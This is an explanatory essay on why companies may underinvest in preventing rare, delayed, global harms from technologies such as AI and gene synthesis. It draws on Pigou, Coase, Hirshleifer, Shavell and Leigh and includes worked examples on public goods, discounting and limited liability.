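# Why companies may not account for the global tail risks of compounding technologies, and how governance can respond

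## Externalities, public goods and slow global risks

Some new technologies carry a small chance of very large harm, which may cross borders, appear years after the decisions that caused it, and fall mostly on people who neither bought nor sold the technology. Economists call such harm an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to an activity that the activity's price doesn't reflect. They call protection from it a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Both ideas imply that companies, left to themselves, will spend too little on prevention. Whether they do so for a given technology depends on who would bear the loss, how late it would come, and whether anyone could make the company pay. Advanced AI is the main case today, but chemicals, oil wells, nuclear power and the ozone layer have a much longer record.

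### A mill, a river and two remedies

Essential Scholars (2023) gives the textbook example of a paper mill whose owner pays nothing to dump waste in a river. Downstream, the waste depletes the water's oxygen, makes fishing poorer and kayaking less pleasant, and raises the bills for treating drinking water. Neither the maker nor the buyer of the paper pays for this damage.

Suppose a paper mill sells paper for $500 a tonne, and each tonne costs $450 to make and does $80 of damage to neighbours downstream. The owner earns $50 a tonne, but the owner and neighbours together lose $30. A filter that would prevent the damage costs $40 a tonne. The owner has no reason to buy it, because it would cut the profit to $10 a tonne and all the benefit would go to other people.

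In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described the general problem as a gap between the private and social product of an investment. The gap arises when someone provides a paid service to one person but also harms others, and nobody can enforce compensation for the harm. Self-interested investors consider only the private product. The remedy named after him is a tax equal to the harm. If the tax is $80 a tonne, the owner will buy a $40 filter to avoid it. Economists say that the tax internalises the cost, because the owner now bears it and so takes it into account. The tax can work without raising any money, but the government has to know roughly what the damage is worth.

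Ronald Coase thought this analysis incomplete. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) explained that standard theory assumed dealing with other people costs nothing, and that on this assumption the tax is unnecessary. If the residents have a right to clean water, the owner will fit the filter for $40 rather than pay them $80 in compensation. If the owner has a right to pollute instead, the residents will offer between $40 and $80 to have the filter fitted. The river ends up clean in both cases and the law determines only who pays, a result known as the Coase theorem.

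Coase called the theorem a stepping stone towards the study of a world where making deals is costly, because people have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the results and settle disputes. He allowed that in that world a tax or a rule might work better than private negotiation, and that only the study of real governments could settle when. People often cite the theorem as a case against regulation, but Coase did not use it that way.

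For a risk that threatens everyone, these costs would prevent any deal. Contacting eight billion people at a dollar each would cost $8 billion, and they would still have to agree on how large the risk is. Each person would do better to let the others pay the company to be careful. Many do not know that they are exposed. No court has settled for all countries whether a developer may impose the risk or the public has a right to be free of it, so the parties have no agreed starting point for bargaining.

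And many of the people affected are not alive yet. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, emphasized this in his May 2026 Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction*. Future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the present generation for protecting them. The two parties in Coase's river example can bargain because both are present, but most of the people on one side of this problem do not exist yet.

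### Four kinds of good

The other half of the diagnosis is about prevention. Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalrous or not) and whether anyone can exclude people who do not pay (excludable or not). The international examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
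|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Commons: ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Fish stocks and the climate are both open to everyone, but fishing fleets take too much from the stocks, while governments and companies do too little to keep the climate stable.

A good's place in the table can change. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues point out in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* that publicness is often a social choice, and that societies have repeatedly moved goods between the public and the private side. A government that issues a limited number of fishing licences makes its coastal stocks more like private property, though a good such as sunlight would be harder to move. Kaul and colleagues call a public good global when its benefits extend across countries, across rich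 and poor, and even across generations. They use the word "bad" for things such as financial contagion, whose costs spread in the same way.

The standard obstacle to supplying public goods is free-riding. Suppose a system for spotting new diseases costs $3 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain a net $7 billion. A country that builds it alone loses $2 billion, while a country that waits for someone else to build it gains $1 billion without paying anything, so all ten have reason to wait. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers, arguing that a company pays for the safety measures it takes while much of the benefit goes to everyone, including its rivals.

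Free-riding has exceptions. If one of the ten countries stood to gain $4 billion, it would build the system by itself and let the others benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might sometimes play this role in AI safety, but add that uncoordinated moves by those powers could also contribute to a race.

### Rare, late and compounding

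A stable climate and a clean river are familiar problems. Three further features make some technological risks harder to handle.

A tail risk is a small chance of a loss far larger than the usual ones. House fires, by contrast, are common enough for insurers to price accurately, with an annual chance that Leigh puts at about 1 in 300. Biological terrorism is much rarer. A count Leigh cites found 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, which caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Of those injuries, 751 came from a single attack in 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee sect contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. Without that attack, the record would look almost harmless. Even the full record gives hardly any guide to the risk of an engineered pandemic, because none of the 33 attacks was one.

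Latency is the time between an act and the appearance of the harm it causes. Workers who breathed in asbestos fibres often fell ill decades later. By then the managers responsible may have retired and the company may have closed. Latency also delays the evidence that would have persuaded others to stop.

This report uses "compounding technology", which is not an established term, to mean a technology whose advances speed up or enable further advances. Capability and exposure can then grow multiplicatively, as money does with compound interest. A technology that improves each year by a fifth of its current level is about 38 times as capable after twenty years, compared with five times if it improves each year by a fifth of its starting level.

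AI is the clearest case, because developers use AI systems in the research that produces the next ones, so a better system can speed up the development of its successor. Leigh worries that the leading developer could then extend its lead faster than outsiders can scrutinize its work. He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly even odds to an "intelligence explosion" after AI reaches human level, meaning that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The survey only measures expert opinion, but it shows that people in the field take strong compounding seriously.

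Gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, compounds in a looser way. Cheaper synthesis lets more laboratories run more experiments, the results improve the tools for designing genes, and better tools make the next experiment easier. Cheaper synthesis also increases the number of people who could do harm. Leigh describes a team that built the horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought to order, in about half a year and for some $100,000. This single case shows roughly how low the barrier had become, but gives little idea of how fast it is falling. The same techniques also speed up work on vaccines, so compounding is not bad in itself.

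Delayed harm and compounding growth are worse together than either is alone. Suppose use of a product grows by 20% each year and its harm takes twenty years to appear. When the first victims fall ill, use is already about 38 times what it was when they were exposed, and new harm will keep appearing for another twenty years even if everyone stops using the product that day.

### What a distant harm is worth today

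Latency matters to a company for a more mundane reason as well. Money invested now grows, so a cost that falls due later weighs less in today's decisions. Discounting is the standard way to work out how much less. A harm *H* that arrives in *t* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, has a present value of

PV = *H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Discounted at 10% a year, a return that investors might well demand from a risky business, $1 trillion of harm in 30 years is equivalent to a loss of about $57 billion today. At 2%, nearer to what many economists favour for long-term public decisions, it is equivalent to about $552 billion, almost ten times as much. If the harm has a one in a hundred chance of happening, it makes sense to spend at most about $570 million to remove that chance at the higher rate, and $5.5 billion at the lower. Even the smaller sum assumes that a company would have to pay for all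 the harm, when in fact it can't lose more than it has.

Estimates for society as a whole vary in the same way. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion, assuming world output of $70 trillion a year, no growth and a 3% discount rate. It then assumed a 10% chance, spread over a century, of a technological catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of this value. Insurance against such a loss would be worth at least $200 billion a year. A 10% discount rate would lower that figure to about $70 billion. The 10% chance of catastrophe is even less certain, since it is based on the opinions of participants at a 2008 conference.

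At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 39 billion lives five centuries from now. Leigh observes that this method makes Christopher Columbus worth more than everyone now alive, and he takes this as a reason to distrust ordinary discount rates where survival is at stake. A company's finance department doesn't have to resolve this moral problem, because it discounts only the money the company will owe, according to when it will owe it.

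### From public spending to human survival

Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954. His paper on what he called collective consumption goods was two and a half pages long, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described what happens to a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking something out.

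A government can tax the mill or fence the pasture within its own country, but no government can do that for the whole world. The literature on global public goods took up this problem from the late 1990s. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) applied the idea to the most extreme case. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed the reduction of such risks as a global public good, which he wrote the market might therefore undersupply. He added that a treaty could fail even if every country would gain from it, because countries may hold out for better terms. His category is narrower than global tail risk, since he listed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but "endurable", but the argument about undersupply applies to both.

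Leigh's lecture has the fullest recent statement of the economics. Leigh makes the probability of extinction depend on two stocks, dangerous capability (*A*) and defensive capacity (*D*):

*p* = *f*(*A*, *D*), where *p* rises with *A* and falls with *D*

Mitigation can slow the growth of *A* or add to *D*. Its benefit to society exceeds its benefit to whoever pays for it, and he gives five reasons for the gap:

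- Future generations would bear much of the loss and have no voice in today's markets or elections. Leigh makes this reason conditional on giving moral weight to people not yet born. (The economist Charles Jones, whom he cites, finds large spending worthwhile without any such weight.)
- Survival is a global public good, so each government can hope that others will pay for safer laboratories or stronger AI safeguards.
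- Innovation leans towards *A*. Capability brings its developer profit or strategic advantage, whereas the gains from *D* spill over to rivals and to later generations.
- The risk itself is uncertain. Without a long record, the estimate that policymakers use may be lower than the true figure, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone.
- Prevention pays badly in politics. When it works nothing happens, so a government earns little credit for it, and a single voter has little to gain from studying the matter.

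The Future of Humanity Institute had made several of these points in 2014. It also argued that regulation concentrates costs on an industry and spreads its benefits thinly, so the lobbying tends to come from the industry. That argument is not among Leigh's five.

Leigh reasons from incentives and does not measure what companies spend on safety or what they ought to spend. Only the third reason is mainly about companies. A tax or a damages award that made developers pay for expected harm would partly correct the lean towards capability, but it would not correct an estimate of the harm that was too low. The fourth reason, that the harm is underestimated, is the most open to dispute, since an estimate built on thin evidence can be too high as easily as too low. Leigh answers that a society that overspends on prevention can cut back later, whereas one that has gone extinct cannot learn from its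 mistake. This argument is weaker the more easily people could recover from the harm.

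## Deciding what kind of collective problem a risk poses

Leigh's five reasons explain why a society may spend too little on prevention, but they do not settle what to do about a particular risk. A tax suits the paper mill because one owner causes the damage and could stop it. It would be no use against an asteroid, which nobody causes. Four questions, taken in order, narrow the choice of remedy:

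1. Who would suffer the harm?
2. Who could prevent it?
3. If several companies or countries have to act, how do their efforts combine?
4. Do they lack a reason to act, or do they not know enough about the danger?

A risk usually poses no collective problem if only customers would suffer and they understand it. A climber who wants a stronger rope can pay for one. Harm to people outside the sale is an externality, and a single AI product can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot might give bad tax advice to a subscriber, who can then cancel, or help somebody design a virus that infects people who were never customers.

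Companies other than the one that creates a danger can sometimes prevent it. The AI developer could block the request for help with the virus, but a company that makes DNA to order could also refuse to ship the sequence. An essay on global technological risks in Angle Journal notes that such companies had become better at spotting orders for sections of smallpox DNA. A rule or tax aimed at one company may be enough where that company can stop the harm by itself, but often no single company or country can.

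### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If *G* is the protection that everyone enjoys and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the efforts of three countries, the rules are:

- **Sum:** *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from.
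- **Weakest link:** *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃). Eradicating a disease works this way, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the others.
- **Best shot:** *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃). Deflecting an asteroid works this way, because one successful mission saves everyone and a weaker second mission adds nothing.

If the three countries contribute 2, 1 and 0 units of effort, they get three units of protection under the sum rule, none under the weakest-link rule and two under the best-shot rule.

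The economist Scott Barrett organised *Why Cooperate?*, his 2007 book on global public goods, around the same three cases. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book explains why climate change belongs under the sum rule. The world could slow warming without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit so little, but it could not eradicate polio without them.

The rule also changes what each country has reason to do. Suppose each of the three countries values the first unit of protection at $6 billion, the second at $3 billion, the third at $1 billion and any further units at nothing. A country's first unit of effort costs $2 billion, its second another $5 billion and its third another $8 billion.

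Under the sum rule, one country will pay $2 billion for a first unit that is worth $6 billion to it, and another will pay $2 billion for a second unit worth $3 billion. No country will pay $2 billion for a third unit, because it would be worth only $1 billion to the country that bought it, even though it would be worth $3 billion to the three together.

Under the weakest-link rule, one unit of protection takes a unit of effort from each of the three countries. Each will pay $2 billion for a benefit of $6 billion if it expects the others to do the same. They have no reason to add a second unit, which would cost them $15 billion in total and be worth $9 billion. No country can free-ride, because one that drops out loses its own protection. But a country that expects another to do nothing will also do nothing, so mistrust can leave all three unprotected.

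Under the best-shot rule, one country pays $2 billion for the first unit and the others rely on it. The cheapest way to get a second unit is for the same country to spend another $5 billion. The second unit would be worth $9 billion to the three countries together but only $3 billion to the country paying, so it stops at one unit.

| Rule | Protection when each country decides alone | Best level for the three together | Combined loss |
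|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 units | 3 units | $1 billion |
| Weakest link | 1 unit, or 0 if they mistrust each other | 1 unit | None, or $12 billion |
| Best shot | 1 unit | 2 units | $4 billion |

Hirshleifer reached the same ranking in general terms. Compared with the sum rule, undersupply tends to be much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the ranking in experiments and found strong support for it. Their players moved in turn, however, which probably helped in the weakest-link games. A player who can see that the other has already contributed has less reason for mistrust, but governments often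 have to decide without that assurance.

Each rule calls for a different remedy. For a sum good, governments need a price or a limit that applies to most of the large contributors, and a penalty for staying out, such as the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They can leave out a few small countries.

For a weakest-link good, every country must contribute, and the obstacle may be poverty. Suppose the third country has hardly any clinics, so its first unit of effort costs $7 billion. It will not spend $7 billion to gain $6 billion, and all three countries go unprotected. A grant of slightly over $1 billion would change its decision, and the other two would gain $4 billion each before paying for the grant. So the remedy is to help the weakest and to let everyone check that the others are doing their part. Barrett concluded more broadly that countries have an interest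 in each other's stability, since a failed state can be the weak link.

For a best-shot good, spreading money evenly would waste most of it. In the example, the leading country would add the second unit if each of the others contributed slightly over $1 billion. The remedy is to share the cost of the strongest effort and agree in advance that everyone may use the result.

### When one actor can harm everyone

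With some technologies, a government, company or laboratory can cause the harm by itself. The essay in Angle Journal calls this a "wildfire", because one person dropping a match is enough to start one. It contrasts this with a commons, where the group can survive a few members who refuse to cooperate.

Its main example is a proposal to cool the planet by adding sulphates to the upper atmosphere. A first programme might cost a few billion dollars, which many countries and hundreds of individuals could afford. To offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, the programme might have to raise sulphate emissions to 15 to 30 times their natural rate for a long period. Volcanoes rarely do more than double that rate, so there is little experience for predicting the effects on the weather. A country that suffers a hurricane every year might start the programme despite this uncertainty.

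It might also go ahead by mistake. Suppose the programme would do the world $100 billion of net harm, and five governments estimate its net value at −$300 billion, −$200 billion, −$100 billion, zero and +$100 billion. The average estimate is correct, but the most optimistic government acts and everyone bears the harm. The essay compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth.

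The danger grows with the number of actors. If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of going ahead when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, this probability is 5% for one actor, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Actors could make better decisions by sharing their estimates first, because each would learn that the others disagree.

Restraint is a weakest-link good, since the least restrained actor sets the level for everyone. Polio eradication is one too, and helping countries that fail to vaccinate works because they usually lack the means. Similar help could make things worse when the problem is restraint, because a country that starts a reckless programme already has the means and wants to use them.

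The essay proposes dividing the path to a dangerous technology into smaller steps. If a treaty bans only the final act, the first violation is already the disaster. If the rules also cover laboratory work, small outdoor trials and the building of a fleet of aircraft, other countries can detect a violation and respond while there is still time. They have to respond firmly even to small violations, or a government could approach the final step gradually.

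This works only if few groups have to be watched and their programmes are too large to hide. The essay offers no solution for a technology that becomes cheap enough for very small groups. It suggests delaying that point by favouring research that makes risky technologies effective at large scale over research that makes them cheap for individuals.

### Three different goods in AI safety

People often discuss AI safety as if it were one good, but it has at least three parts that pose different problems.

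The risk is an externality. If somebody uses a model to shut down a power grid, most of the people who lose electricity will never have dealt with the model's developer. Safety research is largely a public good, because once a laboratory publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can use it.

Public trust is closer to a commons. Every developer depends on customers and governments being willing to let AI into hospitals and banks, and a bad accident at one company uses up some of the trust the others need. Companies therefore have a reason to police each other, perhaps through an industry body that can inspect and expel its members. But they also have a reason to hide accidents, which preserves trust without reducing the risk.

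Some people call the risk a tragedy of the commons because the world can tolerate only so much risk and each developer uses up some of that tolerance. That description fits if governments set a limit on total risk and divide it among developers. Without such a limit, safety is more like a public good, which each developer would prefer others to provide.

In their March 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues describe three layers of public goods in AI:

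- At the technical level are the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, supported by evaluation tools and testing methods that many developers can share. Unlike clean air, people have to build and maintain them.
- At the level of knowledge is scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. It becomes more valuable as more people contribute, although the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.
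- At the institutional level are rules, good practice and plans for responding to incidents. One country can copy another's plan for free, but may not have the specialists to carry it out.

AI safety is distinct from the means of producing it. Everyone gains from safe AI, even if a company patents a testing method or a government keeps one secret. Computing power, research funding and skilled staff, however, are rivalrous and excludable. For example, a researcher employed by one laboratory is not available to another.

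Blomquist and colleagues also apply the three rules for combining efforts. They suggest that shared standards for assessing safety need broad participation, partly because developers may otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. They treat basic monitoring as a weakest-link good and a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a best-shot good. These are illustrations rather than findings. A single safeguard can also fall under two rules. For example, discovering a reliable way to stop models from helping to make weapons is a best-shot problem, but getting developers to use it is a weakest-link problem, because it gives no protection against models from a developer that doesn't use it. A government that funds only the research would therefore leave that risk in place.

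They first warn that safety and capability are often hard to separate. Better tools for understanding how a model works can help people supervise it, but also build a more powerful one. A state that shares such tools may strengthen a rival, which gives it a reason to withhold them that doesn't arise with vaccines or river cleanup. Developers can also present ordinary improvements as safety work, which the paper calls "safety-washing".

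The paper lists some measures that developers could share with little danger, such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls, incident plans and tools for detecting harmful content. It finds that research on making advanced systems follow human intentions is much harder to separate from work that makes those systems more capable. Evaluation frameworks can fall into either group, depending on how much sophisticated AI reasoning they need, so whoever decides what to share will have to look at particular tools rather than broad categories.

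Their second warning is that calling safety everyone's responsibility could weaken accountability, by making it easier for the few companies and states with most of the power to make advanced AI safe to do less. Blomquist and colleagues would start with national and regional measures where those are enough. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed this way. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for example, led to reforms in the United States before it influenced international standards. They add that it would waste time to negotiate a treaty over a safeguard that one company could adopt alone, or to press individual companies to solve a problem that needs several countries.

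Calling safety research a public good can also reduce spending on it, though the label is meant to encourage that spending. A company that expects to pay for safety research and then give it away may do less of it. Poorer countries may fear that safety rules will slow their access to AI, as they feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrial growth.

Anomaly has a more basic reservation about the label. He criticises Barrett for extending it to international bans on therapeutic cloning, because it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion on the subject and because Barrett relies on pessimistic predictions that new technology might prove wrong. Anomaly distinguishes what people collectively want from what a moral theory says they should want. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, so the label fits protection from one. It less clearly fits a general slowdown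 of AI, since people who expect to benefit from faster medical research may reasonably object.

### Developers would die in an extinction too

A serious objection to treating the gravest AI risk as an externality is that AI developers would suffer the harm themselves. The owner of a polluting mill can live upstream, but if AI killed everyone, the developers' executives, their families and their shareholders would die too. It is therefore unclear why rational, well-informed developers would race towards that outcome.

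According to this objection, AI harms outsiders, but so does every technology, and AI also brings outsiders large benefits. On this view, the main danger is that nobody can predict what the wide use of AI will do over several decades. Developers may act unwisely because they don't know the consequences, even if they aren't tempted to impose a known harm on other people.

The two diagnoses lead to different policies. If developers know about a harm and leave others to bear it, and the benefits to outsiders don't outweigh it, a tax or an equivalent rule makes sense. If nobody knows how large the harm is, a government has no sound basis for setting the tax, and a developer that already fears for its own survival doesn't need one. Research into how AI will develop and what it will do to society is more useful in that case.

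Developers do have some stake in survival, as the objection says, but they bear only part of the loss from extinction. Suppose a founder would gain $1 billion by releasing a model early, and early release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Even if the founder values their own life at $10 billion, the added risk costs them only $1 million, so they release the model. They would do so at any added risk below 10%. If each of humanity's eight billion lives is valued at just $1 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 billion. Early release might bring other people benefits worth more than that, but a founder who weighs only their own gains and losses has no reason to check.

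Competition further weakens a founder's personal incentive to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway gains little safety by waiting and may lose the business. Many models of AI races start from this assumption. The argument that developers would be careful because they would die along with everyone else also applies only to extinction. A pandemic that killed 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, would probably leave nearly all of a developer's staff alive.

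Differences of belief are harder to classify as a problem of either ignorance or incentives. If developers disagree about the danger, those who think it small will tend to move first, like the most optimistic government in the sulphate example. If they are wrong, they are acting out of ignorance, but most of the harm falls on other people, and they may have a financial reason not to look for their mistake.

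A company may have too little incentive to study a danger when the potential harm exceeds its assets. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a study could establish beforehand whether it will. If the company would otherwise sell the product, the study is worth $25 billion to society, because it removes a 5% chance of losing $500 billion. But a company with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the study is worth only $1 billion to the company. If the study costs $2 billion, the company will not commission it. Knowledge about a danger is also often a public good, since rivals and regulators can use the results without paying.

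So ignorance and externality are often both present, and research alone may not be enough. Asking what the company would do if it knew the true risk can help show which matters more. A developer mainly needs better evidence if it would cancel a model after learning of a credible 5% chance of catastrophe, but needs a tax, a rule or the threat of damages if it would release the model anyway. Outsiders can't directly observe what a company would do, but they can look at how it responded when its own tests went badly.

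### Risks too rare to learn from

Ignorance can affect the public and its governments as well as developers. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people can see the pasture failing and learn from experience to act together. He argues that rare catastrophes don't offer this chance, and that people misperceive and therefore neglect them.

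He names three causes. The first is the unavailability heuristic, which leads people to overlook dangers when they can't recall an example. The second is mass numbing, in which people's sympathy does not grow with the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of later penalties does too little to restrain those who create the risk. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) wrote that the most extreme risks are too rare for regulators to learn from, too large to arouse the sympathy people usually feel for a single victim, and too destructive for regulators to wait for one to happen before acting. After a regional disaster, by contrast, the survivors can improve the rules.

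There is evidence that people neglect rare losses even when they would bear them themselves. According to the review *High impact low probability events*, homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without insurance, and building owners take earthquake protection less seriously than engineers do. Externalities can't fully explain this, since the owners' own property is at stake. In an experiment reported in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people chose a gamble 79% of the time when its rare outcome was an extreme loss, but only 24% of the time when its rare outcome was an extreme gain. They behaved as if the rare outcome hardly existed, whether it was good or bad. However, a laboratory gamble is very different from a government's decision about pandemics, and governments can employ people to think about events that nobody remembers.

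Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that a vivid recent event can lead people to take excessive precautions, just as the lack of one can lead them to take too few. The public is often more worried than experts about familiar and frightening risks, but Wiener expects it to be less worried than they are about rare catastrophes. This is a problem for standard remedies such as taxing an externality, because a tax needs political support and voters who don't perceive the danger have no reason to demand one.

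Wiener concludes that the best reason to act in advance is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. Many ordinary products have uncertain risks, but a regulator can allow them onto the market gradually and correct mistakes. He also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. For example, a panicked government could do great damage by putting sulphates into the atmosphere to counter climate change.

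### Matching the remedy to the problem

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophic risks differ so much in structure that only tailored remedies offer much hope of improvement. A single technology may need several of the remedies below. For example, an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen puts outsiders at risk. One careless developer could create that risk, and the model may be dangerous in ways that nobody has yet tested.

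| Diagnosis | Example | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One company harms outsiders and could prevent it | Waste from a paper mill | A tax, liability for damage or a direct rule |
| Protection is the sum of many efforts | Greenhouse gas emissions | A price or limit covering the large contributors, with penalties for staying out |
| Protection depends on the weakest link | Polio eradication | Money and expertise for the weakest, and inspection to build trust |
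| Protection depends on the best shot | Asteroid deflection | Shared funding for the strongest effort, and access to the result for all |
| One actor can harm everyone | Sulphates in the upper atmosphere | Controls on the early steps, with a firm response to small violations |
| Users deplete a shared resource | Public trust in AI | Limits on use, or industry standards backed by inspection and expulsion |
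| Developers don't know the danger | Long-run effects of AI | Publicly funded research, and testing before release |
| The public and its governments overlook the danger | An engineered pandemic | Expert foresight and early precautions, after checking what new risks those would create |

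## Estimating how much of the expected harm a company bears

A tax or a damages rule changes little if a company already bears most of the harm it might cause. Nobody can observe that share directly for a catastrophe that has never happened. It is possible to estimate it, however, from the chance of the harm, the company's ability to pay, the chance that anyone makes it pay, and the delay:

Company's expected cost = *p* × min(*H*, *W*) × *q* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

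Society's expected cost = *p* × *H* / (1 + *d*)^*t*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size in dollars and *t* is the number of years before it appears. *W* is the company's assets, meaning everything its owners could lose, and min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the harm and those assets. *q* is the chance that the company has to pay if the harm occurs. The company discounts future costs at a yearly rate *r*, and society at a lower rate *d*.

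Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm after 20 years. The company has assets of $500 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the courts would hold it liable. The company discounts future losses at 10% a year, while society discounts them at 2%. Harm of this size is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

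| Step | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| Multiplied by the 0.1% chance of harm | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Multiplied by the chance of having to pay | $250 million | $10 billion |
| Discounted over 20 years | $37 million | $6.7 billion |

The company bears about 0.6% of the expected harm. Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion today would halve the risk. The precaution would be worth $3.4 billion to society but only $19 million to the company, so a company that looks only at its own costs will not pay for it.

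The 0.1% chance of harm is the least reliable number in the example, but the company's share does not depend on it, because *p* multiplies both costs. If the chance were 1%, the costs would be $372 million and $67 billion, and the share would still be 0.6%. The probability does affect whether the precaution is worth buying. It is worth $1 billion to society if the chance of harm is above roughly 1 in 3,400, but to the company only if the chance is above 1 in 19.

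### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. A company that could not pay the full damages a court might award is judgment-proof, even if it is very rich. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability from an accident like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

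In Shavell's model, the injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). The best choice for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the injurer instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*W*, *H*), where *W* is the injurer's wealth.

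Suppose a chemical plant could cause $1 billion of harm. For simplicity, assume that any harm is immediate, that courts always make the company pay what it can, and that spending on care does not reduce what victims can collect.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society | Cost to a company with $500 million | Cost to a company with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million |
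| $10 million | 5% | $60 million | $35 million | $15 million |
| $30 million | 2% | $50 million | $40 million | $32 million |

Society would want $30 million spent on care. The company with $500 million will spend $10 million, and the one with $100 million will spend nothing.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to run the plant. The richer company will open it for any gain above $35 million, although the plant would cost society $60 million under its management. The poorer company will open it for any gain above $10 million, although the plant would cost society $100 million under its management. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

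These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careful. Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. If courts regard $30 million of care as reasonable, the company with $500 million can escape all liability by spending that much. It would otherwise expect to pay $35 million, so it takes full care. The company with $100 million still takes none. But because a careful company pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, it may continue an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile even when done carefully.

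A judgment-proof company has some reason to make a disaster less likely, but no reason to make it less severe unless it can bring the damage below its own assets. In the AI example, a measure that reduced the possible harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, perhaps by making a dangerous model easier to shut down, would be worth $6.1 billion to society but nothing to the company, because either harm would bankrupt it.

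The $500 billion figure may also be too high or too low. Much of the market value of many technology companies is expected future profit, which victims can't collect if the catastrophe has ended the business. A company can also shield its assets, for example by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns little. But the relevant assets are those the company will have in 20 years. If they grew by 10% a year, they would reach $3.4 trillion, and the growth would exactly offset the company's discounting. Its expected cost would then be $250 million, still less than 4% of society's.

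### Whether anyone can make it pay

A rich company may avoid paying for harm it causes because nobody sues it successfully. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) separates this weakness of liability from a company's inability to pay. The two need different remedies, because compulsory insurance can help when a company lacks money but not when the victims can't show who harmed them.

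The 50% in the example can arise even when each step in holding the company liable is likely to succeed. Suppose investigators have an 80% chance of establishing that an AI model caused the harm and, if they do, an 80% chance of establishing whose model it was. If both succeed, the victims have an 80% chance of winning in court. The company has to pay only if all three happen, and the chance of that is 51%. A delay of 20 years makes each step harder, because records disappear, witnesses die and other possible causes accumulate.

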